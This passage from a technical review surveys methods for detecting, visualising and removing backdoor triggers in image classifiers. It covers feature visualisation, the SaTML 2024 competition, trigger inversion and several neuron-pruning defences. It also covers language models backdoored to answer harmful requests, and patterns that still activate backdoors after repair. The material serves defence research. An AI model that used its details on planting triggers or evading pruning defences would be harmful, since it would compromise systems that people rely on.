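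### What the best methods did differently

The most successful single method, RFLA-Perturb, produces *robust feature-level adversaries*. It adjusts the internal activations of a realistic-image generator until the generator's output, pasted as a patch onto many photographs, makes the classifier give the attacker's label. RFLA-Gen instead retrains the generator so that it can produce many such patches.

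Unlike ordinary feature visualisation, these methods require the patch to change the network's answer on photographs of other things, as a trigger does, and they use a generator to keep the patch close to realistic images. The adversarial-patch method has the same goal but adjusts pixels directly. It scored 30%, compared with 47% for RFLA-Perturb. Most of that gap comes from natural features, where it scored 25% and RFLA-Perturb scored 80%, so the generator seems to help most when the trigger is a real object.

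SNAFUE shows people only real images. Casper and colleagues first make synthetic patches as above, then search about 265,000 natural images for those that produce the most similar activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer. They take the 300 closest, test them on photographs and keep the ten that most raise the classifier's confidence in the attacker's label. Before testing, they discard any image for which the classifier already ranks that label among its top ten. This keeps real albatrosses out of the results without any pruning. But it could also discard a very good match for the trigger, since the network would label that "albatross" too. This may be one reason SNAFUE did poorly on patches. Another possible reason is that natural images contain few emojis.

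Even closely related methods succeeded on different triggers. People recognised the fork 98% of the time from RFLA-Perturb and 1% of the time from RFLA-Gen, while for the strawberry the figures were 10% and 69%. Choosing the best method for each trigger in advance would give an average of 72%. The group that saw all the pictures at once averaged only 49%, so people often couldn't tell which pictures to rely on.

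Casper and colleagues also tried to automate the judging with CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with text and with other images. CLIP's average confidence in the correct answer ranged from 6% for RFLA-Perturb to 21% for Fourier pictures of the class neuron, and its ranking of the methods was nearly the reverse of the human one. More recent models might judge better, but a benchmark scored by CLIP would have led researchers to favour the wrong methods.

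An auditor searching for an unknown trigger would probably do worse than the human scores suggest, because they would have no list of eight options and wouldn't know which class to examine. Ten pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give them 10,000 to look through. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn planted triggers strongly, which may make these triggers easier to find than the faults networks pick up by themselves.

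### The 2024 competition

The researchers then invited others to do better on the same network. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four entries, which 100 people judged with the same kind of multiple-choice questions. The score to beat was the 49% achieved with all nine methods together.

A team led by Jieun Yun set a new record with RFLA-Gen2, a modified version of RFLA-Gen. According to the organisers' page, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, FEUD came second, TextCAVs third and Prototype Generation fourth. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives FEUD's results for each trigger, which average 59% for patches, 13% for styles and 63% for natural features. FEUD's overall average of 45% was below the old record, so only RFLA-Gen2 beat it.

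FEUD synthesises a patch, has a model describe it in words, and uses the patch and description to guide an image generator towards a more realistic version. This works well when the initial patch roughly resembles the trigger. The description of the clownfish patch mentions a clownfish in the water, and 92% of people identified the trigger. When the initial patch is wrong, the later steps produce a realistic picture of the wrong thing. For the jaguar fur trigger, whose target class is a breed of dog called the vizsla, the model described a dog standing in the grass with a toy. FEUD penalises resemblance to the target class, but the dog seems to have appeared in the patch anyway.

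Prototype Generation, which visualises class neurons with very light regularisation, ran into the same problem, as maximising the class score tended to hide triggers behind the stronger natural features of the class. Changing the objective to reward variety among the pictures was meant to capture every facet, but the natural features still tended to dominate. In principle, rewarding variety can find a facet without a photograph of it, which pruning can't do, but the approach came last in this contest.

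In a second challenge, entrants had to identify four more secret natural-feature triggers that the organisers had put in the network. They could submit one guess for each, without multiple-choice options.

| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| TextCAVs | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| FEUD | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Prototype Generation | yes | yes | yes | no |
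| SNAFUE | yes | no | no | no |

This is the best evidence that people can find an unknown trigger in a network of this size. Fifteen of the twenty guesses were right, although the chair trigger worked on only 17.6% of pictures. Two of the wrong guesses with SNAFUE were a barrel for the drum class and boxing gloves for the punching-bag class. Both are closely related to the class, as one would expect if the natural facet had hidden the trigger.

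The two entries that found all four triggers compared the backdoored network with a clean one. TextCAVs uses words instead of synthesised pictures. It turns a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the network's activations, measures how sensitive the class score is to that direction, and lists the words for which the backdoored network is more sensitive than the clean one. RFLA-Gen2 uses differences in how the two networks confuse classes. The comparison separates the facets because a clean network also responds to the drum but not to the carrot. The comparison requires a trustworthy network trained for the same task, which is easy to get for ImageNet but may not exist for a customer's own product.

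Style triggers remained out of reach. Casper and colleagues suggest that current techniques can't interpret them, or that people can't recognise them from pictures.

### Searches since the competition

Much of the later work tests whether a network has a backdoor, without requiring a person to recognise the trigger. Reese and colleagues review TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020 and ran repeated detection contests. One approach, *trigger inversion*, works backwards from the network to a pattern that sets off the backdoor. They describe it as arguably the most successful approach, especially for larger models, but note that the recovered patterns often lack identifiable features or combine them beyond recognition.

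*InverTune* (2025) reconstructs triggers in models like CLIP, typically within a few hundred steps, and uses them to locate the compromised parts of the model. The reconstructed triggers don't have to look like anything recognisable to be useful for this. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) also needs no poisoned photographs, but it has the more demanding goal of finding triggers that someone could wear or carry, rather than changes scattered over the whole image.

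### When a different pattern counts as a success

The human surveys count a visualisation as a success only if people can match it to the planted trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) argues that this view of a backdoor is too narrow, because many different patterns can activate the same backdoor. A network reduces an image to far fewer numbers, from 3,072 pixel values to 512 activations in the paper's experiments with small images. Many changes to the pixels can therefore produce much the same change in the activations, and the planted trigger is only one of them.

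To find others, they first measure what the planted trigger does inside the network:

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

Here μ_clean lists the average activations just before the final layer for clean pictures, and μ_trig lists them for the same pictures with the trigger added. The result d is the *backdoor direction*. In one ten-class network, moving the activations of clean pictures along d raised the average probability of the attacker's label from about 7% to nearly 100%.

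They then adjust the pixels of a clean picture x, within a fixed limit, to maximise

J(x) = −CE(f(x), t) + β⟨φ(x), d⟩

The first term rewards the attacker's label t, the second rewards activations φ(x) that point along d, and the constant β sets the balance between them. When each pixel value could change by up to an eighth of its range, the search succeeded on 63% to 100% of pictures across 24 combinations of dataset, network and attack.

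The new patterns also worked on repaired networks. On ten-class networks, two published defences cut the planted trigger's success rate to between 8% and 21%, where 10% is chance, but the new patterns still succeeded on 63% to 87% of pictures.

These results are weaker evidence of collisions than they seem. Small, carefully chosen changes to the pixels can usually fool clean networks too, and Abad and colleagues don't report how often the same search succeeds on a network without a backdoor. They acknowledge that a high success rate alone doesn't prove that a pattern uses the backdoor, and rely on d to tell whether it does. But their search rewards alignment with d, so finding alignment afterwards doesn't independently confirm that the pattern uses the backdoor.

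The direction d may also not be specific to the backdoor. In the simplified neuron, a pattern can raise S through the fish detector F or the bird detector B, and only F belongs to the backdoor. If real albatrosses also move the activations along d, then d partly measures "albatross". *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) gives some reason for concern, because it found that for stealthier triggers, ordinary adversarial changes towards the attacker's label resemble the backdoor direction in fairly early layers. Measuring how far clean photographs of the target class lie along d would be a good control.

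Computing d also requires the trigger, so it is possible in a benchmark, where the experimenter planted the trigger, but not in a blind audit. An auditor with a clean version of the network can run a simpler test by pasting the same patch onto many new photographs and running them through both networks. If the patch produces "albatross" only in the suspect network, it probably exploits something that the clean one never learned. That result doesn't prove sabotage, since Reese and colleagues found that networks can develop similar weaknesses from ordinary training data.

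How closely a visualisation must resemble the trigger depends on its use. A pattern that works through F is enough to reject a suspect network, even if it looks like static. Warning staff about fish stickers, or searching old footage for past attacks, requires a picture that someone can recognise as a fish. Even the exact trigger may not be enough to repair the network. When Abad and colleagues retrained a network to ignore the patterns they had found, a new search in many cases succeeded almost as often as before.

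By this standard, the 2023 survey may have undercounted successes. An adversarial patch that nobody matched to the strawberry could still have worked by activating the strawberry's backdoor. The survey can't show whether this happened, but testing the saved patches on the network from before the poisoning would help.

SPADE needs a photograph that carries the trigger, and a pattern found without knowing the trigger might serve as a substitute. If the pattern excites F, pruning the network for a photograph with that pattern should preserve the connection from F to the albatross neuron, whose visualisation might then show a recognisable fish. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues did not try this, as all their triggered photographs carried the real emoji. Abad and colleagues' patterns may be too fragile, because they fitted each one to a single photograph and SPADE crops and recolours every copy.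 The patches from RFLA-Perturb would be a better starting point, since that method already requires them to work on different photographs and under random transformations.

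## Removing or exciting neurons in backdoored models

Removing a neuron and measuring how the network's outputs change is a more direct way to find out what the neuron does than synthesising an image that activates it. If silencing a few neurons stops the fish emoji from producing "albatross" while every ordinary photograph keeps its label, the backdoor had its own neurons. If silencing them also stops the network from recognising real albatrosses, some of them may have contributed to normal classification too.

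The albatross class neuron has to be shared, because both the bird and the fish raise its score. The neurons before it may or may not be shared. In S = uB + vF, the fish has its own detector F, and removing F ends the backdoor without affecting the response to the bird. But a real network may have an earlier neuron M that responds to both white feathers and cartoon scales. Removing M would damage both responses, but cutting only some of the connections into M might damage just one.

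Most researchers who remove neurons want to repair the network. They prune it once and use it for all later images, so it still has to recognise dogs, teapots and albatrosses. SPADE makes a new trace for each image and removes connections rather than whole neurons. Both approaches can use inactivity to decide what to remove. A trace for a clean albatross image loses both the fish detector and the teapot detectors. Across many clean photographs, however, the teapot detectors are sometimes active, while the fish detector's average activation should stay close to zero.

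### The dormant-neuron assumption

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) describes an early defence based on this idea. Liu and colleagues reasoned that a network that learns a backdoor without losing accuracy must have had spare capacity, and that the backdoor uses neurons that stay dormant on clean pictures. Gu and colleagues had already seen such neurons in their road-sign network, and Liu and colleagues also found them in backdoored face and speech recognisers.

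The defender runs clean validation data through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons in order, starting with the least active. At first nothing changes, because these neurons respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs. Then the attack success rate drops sharply while clean accuracy stays about the same. The defender stops when clean accuracy starts to fall.

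Liu and colleagues stopped removing neurons once clean accuracy had dropped by 4%. By then, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces with sunglasses as the trigger, from 77% to 13% for spoken digits with added noise, and from 98% to 35% for road signs with a Post-it note.

The collapse came only after pruning had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer. This fits the idea of separate backdoor neurons, but the test is imprecise because most of the layer was gone. The order of removal also depends only on activity on clean inputs, so it can't distinguish a fish detector from a detector for something rare and harmless.

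Liu and colleagues also showed that backdoor neurons are not always dormant on clean inputs, because an attacker who expects pruning can make clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons. They therefore added a short round of retraining on clean data after pruning. In some cases, the combination reduced attack success to 0% and clean accuracy by only 0.4%. But retraining changes the remaining weights, so this result is not evidence that the backdoor used separate neurons.

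### Neurons that are easy to provoke

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, replaced low activity with a different sign of a backdoor. They scale each neuron's weights w and constant b up or down by a limited fraction, so that its output becomes

h′ = φ((1 + δ)w·h + (1 + ξ)b)

where h is the list of activations from the layer before. They then search for the values of δ and ξ, between −ε and ε, that cause the most errors on clean pictures.

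Suppose a clean photograph gives the fish detector a weighted input of 0.6 and the detector's constant is −0.7. The sum is −0.1, so ReLU outputs zero. With ε = 0.4, the search can raise the weighted input to 0.84 and change the constant from −0.7 to −0.42. The detector then outputs 0.42, as it might if the photograph contained a faint fish.

Wu and Wang compared three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and found that such changes caused more errors in the two backdoored networks than in the clean one. Most of the backdoored networks' errors were predictions of the attacker's label, although no picture contained a trigger.

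To find the responsible neurons, they give each neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1 and minimise

α·L(m⊙w, b) + (1 − α)·max L((m + δ)⊙w, (1 + ξ)⊙b)

where L is the error on clean pictures, ⊙ multiplies all of a neuron's weights by that neuron's value, and the maximum is over the permitted δ and ξ. The first term keeps the network accurate. The second lowers the mask of any neuron that is easy to provoke. Neurons whose masks end below 0.2 are then removed, and the others keep their original weights.

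With 500 clean pictures, this cut the attack success rate by an average of 96.4 points across six attacks, bringing it below 1% for five of them. Clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Fine-Pruning cut attack success by 76.3 points and clean accuracy by 2.0 points in the same tests.

Adversarial neuron pruning needs to remove only about 5% of the neurons in ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet50. For one attack, removing 233 of the 4,810 neurons reduced the attack success rate to 0.46%. Which neurons are removed matters more than how many. When Wu and Wang searched more thoroughly for harmful changes, with the same large ε, the method removed 296 neurons but left attack success at 31%. According to them, a strong enough search makes too many harmless neurons look suspicious.

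The clearest evidence of separate neurons comes from a small digit classifier. Removing two neurons in its second layer lowered attack success to 0.43% and left clean accuracy at 99.04%. Removing 150 neurons in the fully connected layer left attack success at 4.42% and cut clean accuracy to 92.48%. A trigger can therefore be much easier to isolate in one layer than in another layer of the same network.

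Wu and Wang describe backdoor neurons as mixed with other neurons, but they don't mean mixed-feature neurons. When they learned the masks without the provoking step, removing the lowest-ranked neurons stopped the attack but also reduced accuracy, because useful neurons ranked just as low. This shows that the ranking separated backdoor neurons from useful ones poorly, but each neuron could still have had a single function.

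### Two populations in one neuron

In 2022, Zheng, Tang and colleagues, in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, looked for neurons that treat clean and triggered pictures differently. They work with pre-activations, the values that go into ReLU. If a fraction ρ of the training pictures carries the trigger, they assume that a neuron's pre-activations follow

(1 − ρ)·N(μ, σ²) + ρ·N(μ̂, σ̂²)

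where N(μ, σ²) is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The means for clean pictures (μ) and triggered pictures (μ̂) nearly coincide in an ordinary neuron and lie far apart in a backdoor neuron.

A defender who has the poisoned training data can use entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

h = −∫ p(z) log p(z) dz

Among all distributions with the same variance, the bell curve has the highest entropy, so a neuron whose distribution has two separate humps has lower entropy. After rescaling every neuron to the same variance, Zheng and colleagues remove those whose entropy is more than u standard deviations below their layer's average. They use u = 3 for CIFAR-10 and u = 4 for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

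A defender with only clean pictures can use the averages that batch normalisation layers store during training. In a backdoored network, these averages include the triggered pictures. Zheng and colleagues compare the stored mean μ̃ and standard deviation σ̃ with the values μ and σ from clean pictures, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

D = log(σ̃/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ̃)²)/(2σ̃²) − ½

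They remove neurons whose D is more than u standard deviations above the layer's average.

The next table gives the attack success rate, in percent, on CIFAR-10 after each repair.

| Attack | Before | Fine-Pruning | Adversarial neuron pruning | Entropy | Stored averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, one target label | 100.00 | 2.97 | 3.53 | 0.86 | 1.60 |
| Patch, each class moved to the next | 93.89 | 66.82 | 86.22 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
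| Clean-label patch | 98.83 | 99.36 | 11.76 | 0.91 | 7.03 |
| Slight warping | 99.67 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 2.80 | 3.39 |
| Blended pattern | 99.62 | 90.92 | 5.03 | 2.24 | 2.71 |
| Reflection | 98.40 | 75.98 | 26.96 | 8.90 | 6.48 |
| Different trigger for each picture | 97.91 | 16.13 | 10.61 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Both new rules keep clean accuracy within 0.9 points of the original. The entropy rule has the advantage of using poisoned data, but the stored-average rule does almost as well without it and takes 0.39 seconds. The rules are less reliable on Tiny-ImageNet. They nearly eliminate the warping attack, which still succeeds 87% of the time after adversarial neuron pruning. However, they only reduce the reflection attack's success rate to 17% and 24%, while adversarial neuron pruning reduces it to 0.2%.

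These experiments poisoned 10% of the training pictures, which helps the stored-average rule a great deal. For example, a fish detector might have a clean mean of 0, a triggered mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 for both. At 10% poisoning, the stored variance rises from 1 to 3.25, and D is about 0.28. In the SPADE experiments, each trigger was on only 400 of 1.2 million training photographs. At that rate, D would be about 0.00002, far below the random error from estimating a mean and variance on 500 pictures, so the rule would probably miss the fish detector.

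Two humps also don't show that a neuron belongs only to the backdoor, because a neuron that responds moderately to feathers and strongly to the emoji would have them too. Clean accuracy barely changes after removal, which is better evidence for separate neurons.

### Exciting "ghost" neurons

Instead of removing neurons, Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, switched them on. Their aim was to detect backdoored networks using only clean pictures. They work on the layer just before the class neurons and go through the classes one by one:

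1. Run clean pictures through the network and calculate how much each neuron contributes to the score of the chosen class, even though the network gives a different answer. This is the *counterfactual attribution*.
2. Average the attributions over the pictures and rank the neurons.
3. Starting at the top of the ranking, set more and more neurons to twice the highest activation found anywhere in the layer, and record how accuracy falls.

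Exciting a few neurons makes accuracy drop sharply in a backdoored network but more gradually in a clean one. Sikka and colleagues call the suspicious neurons "ghost" neurons, and train a second network to detect backdoors from the accuracy curves of all the classes.

They describe ghost neurons as polysemantic, responding both to patterns of real classes and to the trigger. As evidence, they report that the neurons with high attributions on triggered pictures also have high attributions on clean ones, and that heat maps for one ghost neuron highlight both the trigger and other parts of the pictures.

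This is some evidence that the ghost neurons aren't completely dormant on clean pictures. One of the two attribution methods multiplies a neuron's activation by its gradient, so a neuron that output exactly zero on every clean picture would score zero and never reach the top of the ranking. But a neuron can score high without being useful on clean pictures. In the simplified albatross neuron, a fish detector with a stray activation of 0.1 and a weight of 10 contributes as much as a bird detector with an activation of 1 and a weight of 1. Removing the ghost neurons and measuring accuracy on clean pictures would show whether the normal part of their response matters.

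The detector's results suggest that triggers are often, but not always, concentrated in a few neurons. Sikka and colleagues report the AUC, which here is the probability that the detector rates a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one. The AUC was 0.95 for digit classifiers, 0.89 for the road-sign classifiers in the TrojAI programme's first set, and 0.75 and 0.72 for its second and third sets, which were more varied. In the second set, it was 0.83 for polygon triggers and 0.65 for image filters that change the whole picture.

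The result also depends on how many classes the trigger affects. The AUC was 0.95 for triggers that work on every class and 0.55, close to guessing, for those that work on only one. Two of the SPADE triggers, including the green star for wallets, work on only one class. The network has to combine evidence for the star with evidence for a wallet, which makes the trigger more likely to share neurons with normal features.

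### A mask and its inverse

The methods so far try to identify backdoor neurons and remove them. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, also test the network with the clean components removed. If they have divided the neurons correctly, the network should classify pictures normally without the backdoor components and still respond to the trigger without the clean ones.

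A component here is a channel, the output of one convolutional filter. Each has two learned numbers between 0 and 1, a and s, which determine its value in the mask (a′) and in the inverse mask (ā′):

a′ = σ(k(a − ½)) + s·σ(k(½ − a))

ā′ = σ(k(½ − a)) + s·σ(k(a − ½))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and k = 20 makes it steep enough to act almost like a switch.

| a | s | Mask | Inverse mask |
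|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | keep | remove |
| 0.1 | 0 | remove | keep |
| any value | 1 | keep | keep |

Dunnett and colleagues call a component "selected" when s is near 0. The mask assigns each selected component to one side or the other, so their description of the selection as finding components critical to both tasks does not mean that each one serves both. Components that serve both tasks, or that the method is not forced to assign, stay in a common backbone that neither mask affects. Without this backbone, the two masks would have to split the whole network into two working halves.

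Learning the masks requires a measure of whether two networks agree. If q and r are their lists of class probabilities, then

Agree(q, r) = −log Σ q_c r_c

Disagree(q, r) = −log(1 − Σ q_c r_c)

The sum is the probability that two labels, one drawn from each list, are the same. Minimising Agree makes the answers more similar, and minimising Disagree makes them less similar.

The method first uses clean pictures to identify the components that matter for normal classification. It adjusts a and s so that the network with the mask agrees with the original and the network with the inverse mask disagrees. A further term penalises the sum of the s values. Dunnett and colleagues say this term prevents excessive pruning, although the formula as printed would push s towards 0 and make more components eligible for removal.

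It then has to find substitutes for the unknown trigger. For each clean picture, it searches for a change to the pixels that minimises

Disagree(p̂, p) + Agree(p̂, p̂_inv)

where p is the original network's answer to the clean picture, p̂ its answer to the altered picture, and p̂_inv the answer to the altered picture from the network with the inverse mask. The change therefore has to alter the original network's answer, and the network that has lost its clean components has to give the same wrong answer. This favours changes that work through the backdoor. An ordinary disturbance that hides the bird would depend more on components the inverse mask has removed.

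Finally, the method updates both masks so that the masked network gives the correct answer despite the substitute trigger, while the earlier requirements still hold. It repeats the last two stages until the masks converge.

The substitutes seem biased towards the backdoor. In most cases, the network assigns them the attacker's label more often than chance, although that label is not an input to the method. The more often the network assigns them that label, the better the repair works.

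Dunnett and colleagues tested the method on 288 combinations of attack, architecture, dataset and poisoning rate. The table gives median results, in percent, with ten clean pictures per class. The loss of clean accuracy is relative to the accuracy before repair. The last column shows how far the repaired network's accuracy on triggered pictures is below the original clean accuracy. Lower is better for all three numbers.

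| Method | Type | Loss of clean accuracy | Attack success | Shortfall on triggered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | pruning and retraining | 6.2 | 6.0 | 56.1 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | pruning | 0.0 | 25.2 | 58.5 |
| Invertible masks | pruning | 9.8 | 4.7 | 28.5 |
| FT-SAM | retraining | 3.6 | 4.8 | 33.7 |
| SAU | retraining | 11.6 | 2.0 | 42.1 |

The last column shows the main strength of invertible masks, which restore the correct answer more often than any of the nine rivals when there are two or ten clean pictures per class. With many repair methods, the model stops labeling the dog with the emoji as an albatross but still doesn't label it as a dog. With 100 clean pictures per class, the retraining method FT-SAM does better than invertible masks on all three measures.

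The method also reduces clean accuracy more than the other pruning methods do, with a median loss of 6.5% even when it has 100 pictures per class. If some neurons served only the backdoor and the rest served only the clean task, a perfect mask could remove the backdoor without reducing clean accuracy. The loss may come from shared components or from mistakes in assigning them. In either case, the division is less sharp than the success of adversarial neuron pruning on CIFAR-10 suggested.

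Across all the tests, the method selected only between 0.2% and 13% of the network's components and left the rest in the common backbone. The backbone components do not necessarily serve both functions, because nothing in the method favors assigning a component if leaving it in the backbone does no harm.

The repair failed in the test closest to the albatross case. On ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, patch triggers still worked 90% of the time after a repair with ten clean pictures per class, and 63% of the time with 100. Dunnett and colleagues write that performance on ImageNette closely matches the other datasets, which is true of the two other attacks they tried but not of patch triggers.

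A simulated attacker also adapted the triggered pictures to the repaired road-sign networks. In six of the ten cases, the networks again assigned the attacker's label to more than 50% of pictures. The backdoor may have survived in the backbone, or the adapted changes may be ordinary adversarial ones that would also fool a clean network.

Unlike SPADE, the inverse mask doesn't need a photograph that contains the trigger, so it might help an auditor who has only clean photographs. If it removes the bird detectors and keeps the fish detector, a feature visualisation of the albatross neuron in the masked network might show the fish. Dunnett and colleagues used the masks for repair and did not try this. The visualisation would probably also fail on networks like the one for ImageNette, where the masks fail to find the patch.

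### Damage that average accuracy hides

Much of the evidence that backdoors use separate neurons is that removing those neurons hardly changes clean accuracy. But clean accuracy is an average over all classes, and removing a neuron that responds to both albatrosses and a fish emoji would mostly affect accuracy on one class. If an ImageNet classifier could no longer recognise any albatrosses, its average accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points.

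Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, therefore measured each class separately. For class c, they define the loss as

D_c = max(0, A_c(before) − A_c(after))

where A_c is accuracy on clean pictures of that class. Gains in other classes can't cancel this loss, as they can in an average. They chose each repair as a defender's usual test would, requiring an attack success rate of at most 10% and then taking the version with the highest overall accuracy. Only then did they look at the classes.

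The results for adversarial neuron pruning, in percentage points, are averages over three repairs. GTSRB is a collection of German road signs.

| Dataset and attack | Change in overall accuracy | Loss in attacker's class | Largest loss in another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | −1.20 | 15.53 | 2.03 |
| CIFAR-10, warping | +1.27 | 2.47 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-100, patch | −1.91 | 52.00 | 24.33 |
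| CIFAR-100, warping | +2.20 | 16.67 | 10.33 |
| CIFAR-100, different trigger for each picture | +0.22 | 1.00 | 11.33 |
| GTSRB, patch | −0.33 | 0.00 | 7.12 |

For the patch trigger on CIFAR-100, overall accuracy fell by less than two points, while accuracy on the attacker's class fell by 52 points. If the same happened to the albatross network, the repair would stop the network from outputting "albatross" in response to the fish, but the network would also miss many real albatrosses.

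This weakens the case that adversarial neuron pruning removes only backdoor neurons. Some of the removed neurons must have helped to recognise the attacker's class. They could be shared neurons, or the method could have removed some bird detectors along with the fish detector. Exciting either kind of detector pushes the network towards "albatross", so the selection rule does not reliably distinguish them.

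The damage doesn't always fall on the attacker's class. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair method that Song and colleagues report, the attacker's class was never the worst affected. On CIFAR-100 with the patch trigger, Fine-Pruning lowered the attacker's class by only 3.3 points but another class by 16. Different repair methods also tended to damage different classes. If sharing neurons with the backdoor explained all the damage, one would expect the methods to agree more.

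Class averages can likewise hide damage to individual pictures. If the network starts getting ten albatross photographs wrong and ten others right, the class shows no loss of accuracy. But a class's loss does give the minimum number of pictures that are newly wrong. CIFAR-100 has 100 test pictures per class, so a loss of 52 points means the network now gets at least 52 pictures wrong that it used to get right. Song and colleagues leave groups finer than classes to future work. Comparing the answers picture by picture would be simple and more relevant to SPADE, which explains one picture at a time.

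### When neurons are separate and when they are shared

Experiments on language models have had mixed results. *ToxScreen*, by Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), is a collection of about 800 backdoored language models. The researchers expected general ability to be spread widely through a model and a backdoor to occupy a small part of it, so that pruning would remove the backdoor first. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 0.25.

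In some models, the trigger makes them answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. Removing half of the attention heads (units that pass information between words) cut this backdoor's success from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the other main layers cut it to 7%. MMLU scores fell to between 0.43 and 0.45, about three quarters of their original level. In other models, the trigger makes the tone negative. Removing half of the same parts cut this backdoor's success from 46% to about 26%, and the MMLU score from 0.58 to about 0.44.

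Hughes and colleagues conclude that the refusal backdoor is more localised than general ability and the negative-tone backdoor is not. The difference between the backdoors is real but smaller than this conclusion suggests. Counting only MMLU points above random guessing, the models lost roughly 40% of their general ability in both cases. The refusal backdoor lost between 52% and 67% of its success, and the negative-tone backdoor lost 43%.

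At 90% sparsity, the negative-tone backdoor's success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU scores fell to the level of guessing. A badly damaged model may write text that the automatic judge counts as negative even without the trigger, so the higher rates don't necessarily show that the backdoor survived. Testing the same pruned models without the trigger would help check this. Damage could also make the refusal backdoor look weaker than it is, because a model that writes nonsense can't give a harmful answer.

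These tests also removed heads, layers and small weights chosen without regard to the backdoor. They show that such cuts don't isolate the negative-tone backdoor, but removing better-chosen neurons still might. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) reports similar evidence from spiking networks, in which neurons communicate through brief pulses. Pruning those networks did not remove a trigger held in neurons that also did normal work.

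The evidence for separate neurons is strongest for small image classifiers in which a trigger works on every class and appears on many relabelled training pictures. Training then strongly favors a detector for the trigger alone, and removing a few neurons in the right layer can stop the attack. The trigger is more likely to share neurons with ordinary features when it works only together with a particular kind of object, when it changes the whole input, or when the attacker has trained the network to resist pruning. The SPADE network falls between these cases. Its triggers are crisp patches on relabelled pictures, but they are rare in the training data, and two of the four work on only one class.

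A fairly simple experiment could settle the matter for that network. Zheng and colleagues define a neuron's sensitivity to the backdoor as

L_bd(network) − L_bd(network without the neuron)

where L_bd is the network's error on triggered pictures, judged against their correct labels. One could calculate this for every neuron and also measure how much each removal hurts accuracy on clean albatrosses. A neuron that matters for only one of the two belongs to one facet, and a neuron that matters for both is shared. Since other neurons can sometimes make up for a missing one, the experimenter would also need to remove neurons in small groups.

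## Other ways to separate trigger features from object features

SPADE can show the fish trigger only if someone supplies a photograph containing it. Other methods sort a collection of images, filter the network's activations, examine a suspected trigger, or replace neurons with a different set of features. Two of these methods don't need a photograph containing the trigger, but they produce a repaired network or a verdict rather than a picture of the trigger.

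### Sorting the images first

Multifaceted feature visualisation, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2016, leaves the network unchanged and changes the image from which the search for a picture starts. For a class neuron, it records a late layer's 4,096 activations for each of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class. It reduces each set of activations to a point on a plane, sorts the points into ten clusters and averages the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster. Gradient ascent then starts from each average in turn. For the "movie theater" neuron, this gave separate pictures of rows of seats and of the building's front.

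An auditor who had the poisoned training data could try this on the albatross neuron, because the 400 relabelled photographs would belong to the class and might form a separate cluster. But the emoji is in a different place in each photograph. If it covers 8% of the picture, as in the benchmark by Casper and colleagues, only about one in twelve photographs has it at any given pixel, so the fish would barely show in the average and the search might still end at the bird.

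Nguyen and colleagues also describe an earlier method that is closer to SPADE. In 2015, Wei and others blocked some of the network's pathways during the backward pass that guides the search. This sometimes revealed a second facet of a class neuron, but never a third.

### Splitting one neuron into several

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) sorts images by what drives the neuron. It assumes that a neuron is mixed because several circuits, each made of different neurons in earlier layers, lead into it. The method has five steps.

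1. Run a large set of images through the network and keep the 100 that excite the chosen neuron most.
2. For each image, calculate how much every neuron in the layer below contributes to the chosen neuron's activation.
3. Sort the 100 lists of contributions into clusters.
4. Treat each cluster as a "virtual" neuron, and show what it responds to with crops from its images.
5. For any new image, calculate the same list and assign it to the nearest cluster.

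The contribution in step 2 is

R_i = A_i · ∂A_k/∂A_i

where A_k is the activation of the chosen neuron and A_i that of neuron i in the layer below. For a neuron that computes 1 × bird + 2 × emoji, this is each input times its weight. A clean albatross photograph with inputs (3, 0.1) has the list (3, 0.2), and a triggered photograph with inputs (0.1, 4) has the list (0.1, 8). The two lists are far apart, so the photographs would end up in different clusters.

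An earlier method, by O'Mahony and colleagues (2023), clusters the activations themselves. These reflect everything in the photograph, whether or not it affects the neuron. The method might group a boat with the fish emoji on it with the albatrosses because both photographs contain sea. In PURE, the sea affects the clustering only to the extent that it activates the albatross neuron.

Dreyer and colleagues tested the method on neurons in the second-to-last layer of three ImageNet networks. It split one ResNet50 neuron into separate features for printed letters and orcas, and another into features for lipstick and boars. Most neurons gained little from splitting, but a few hundred of the 2,048 gained more, which suggests that those neurons were mixed.

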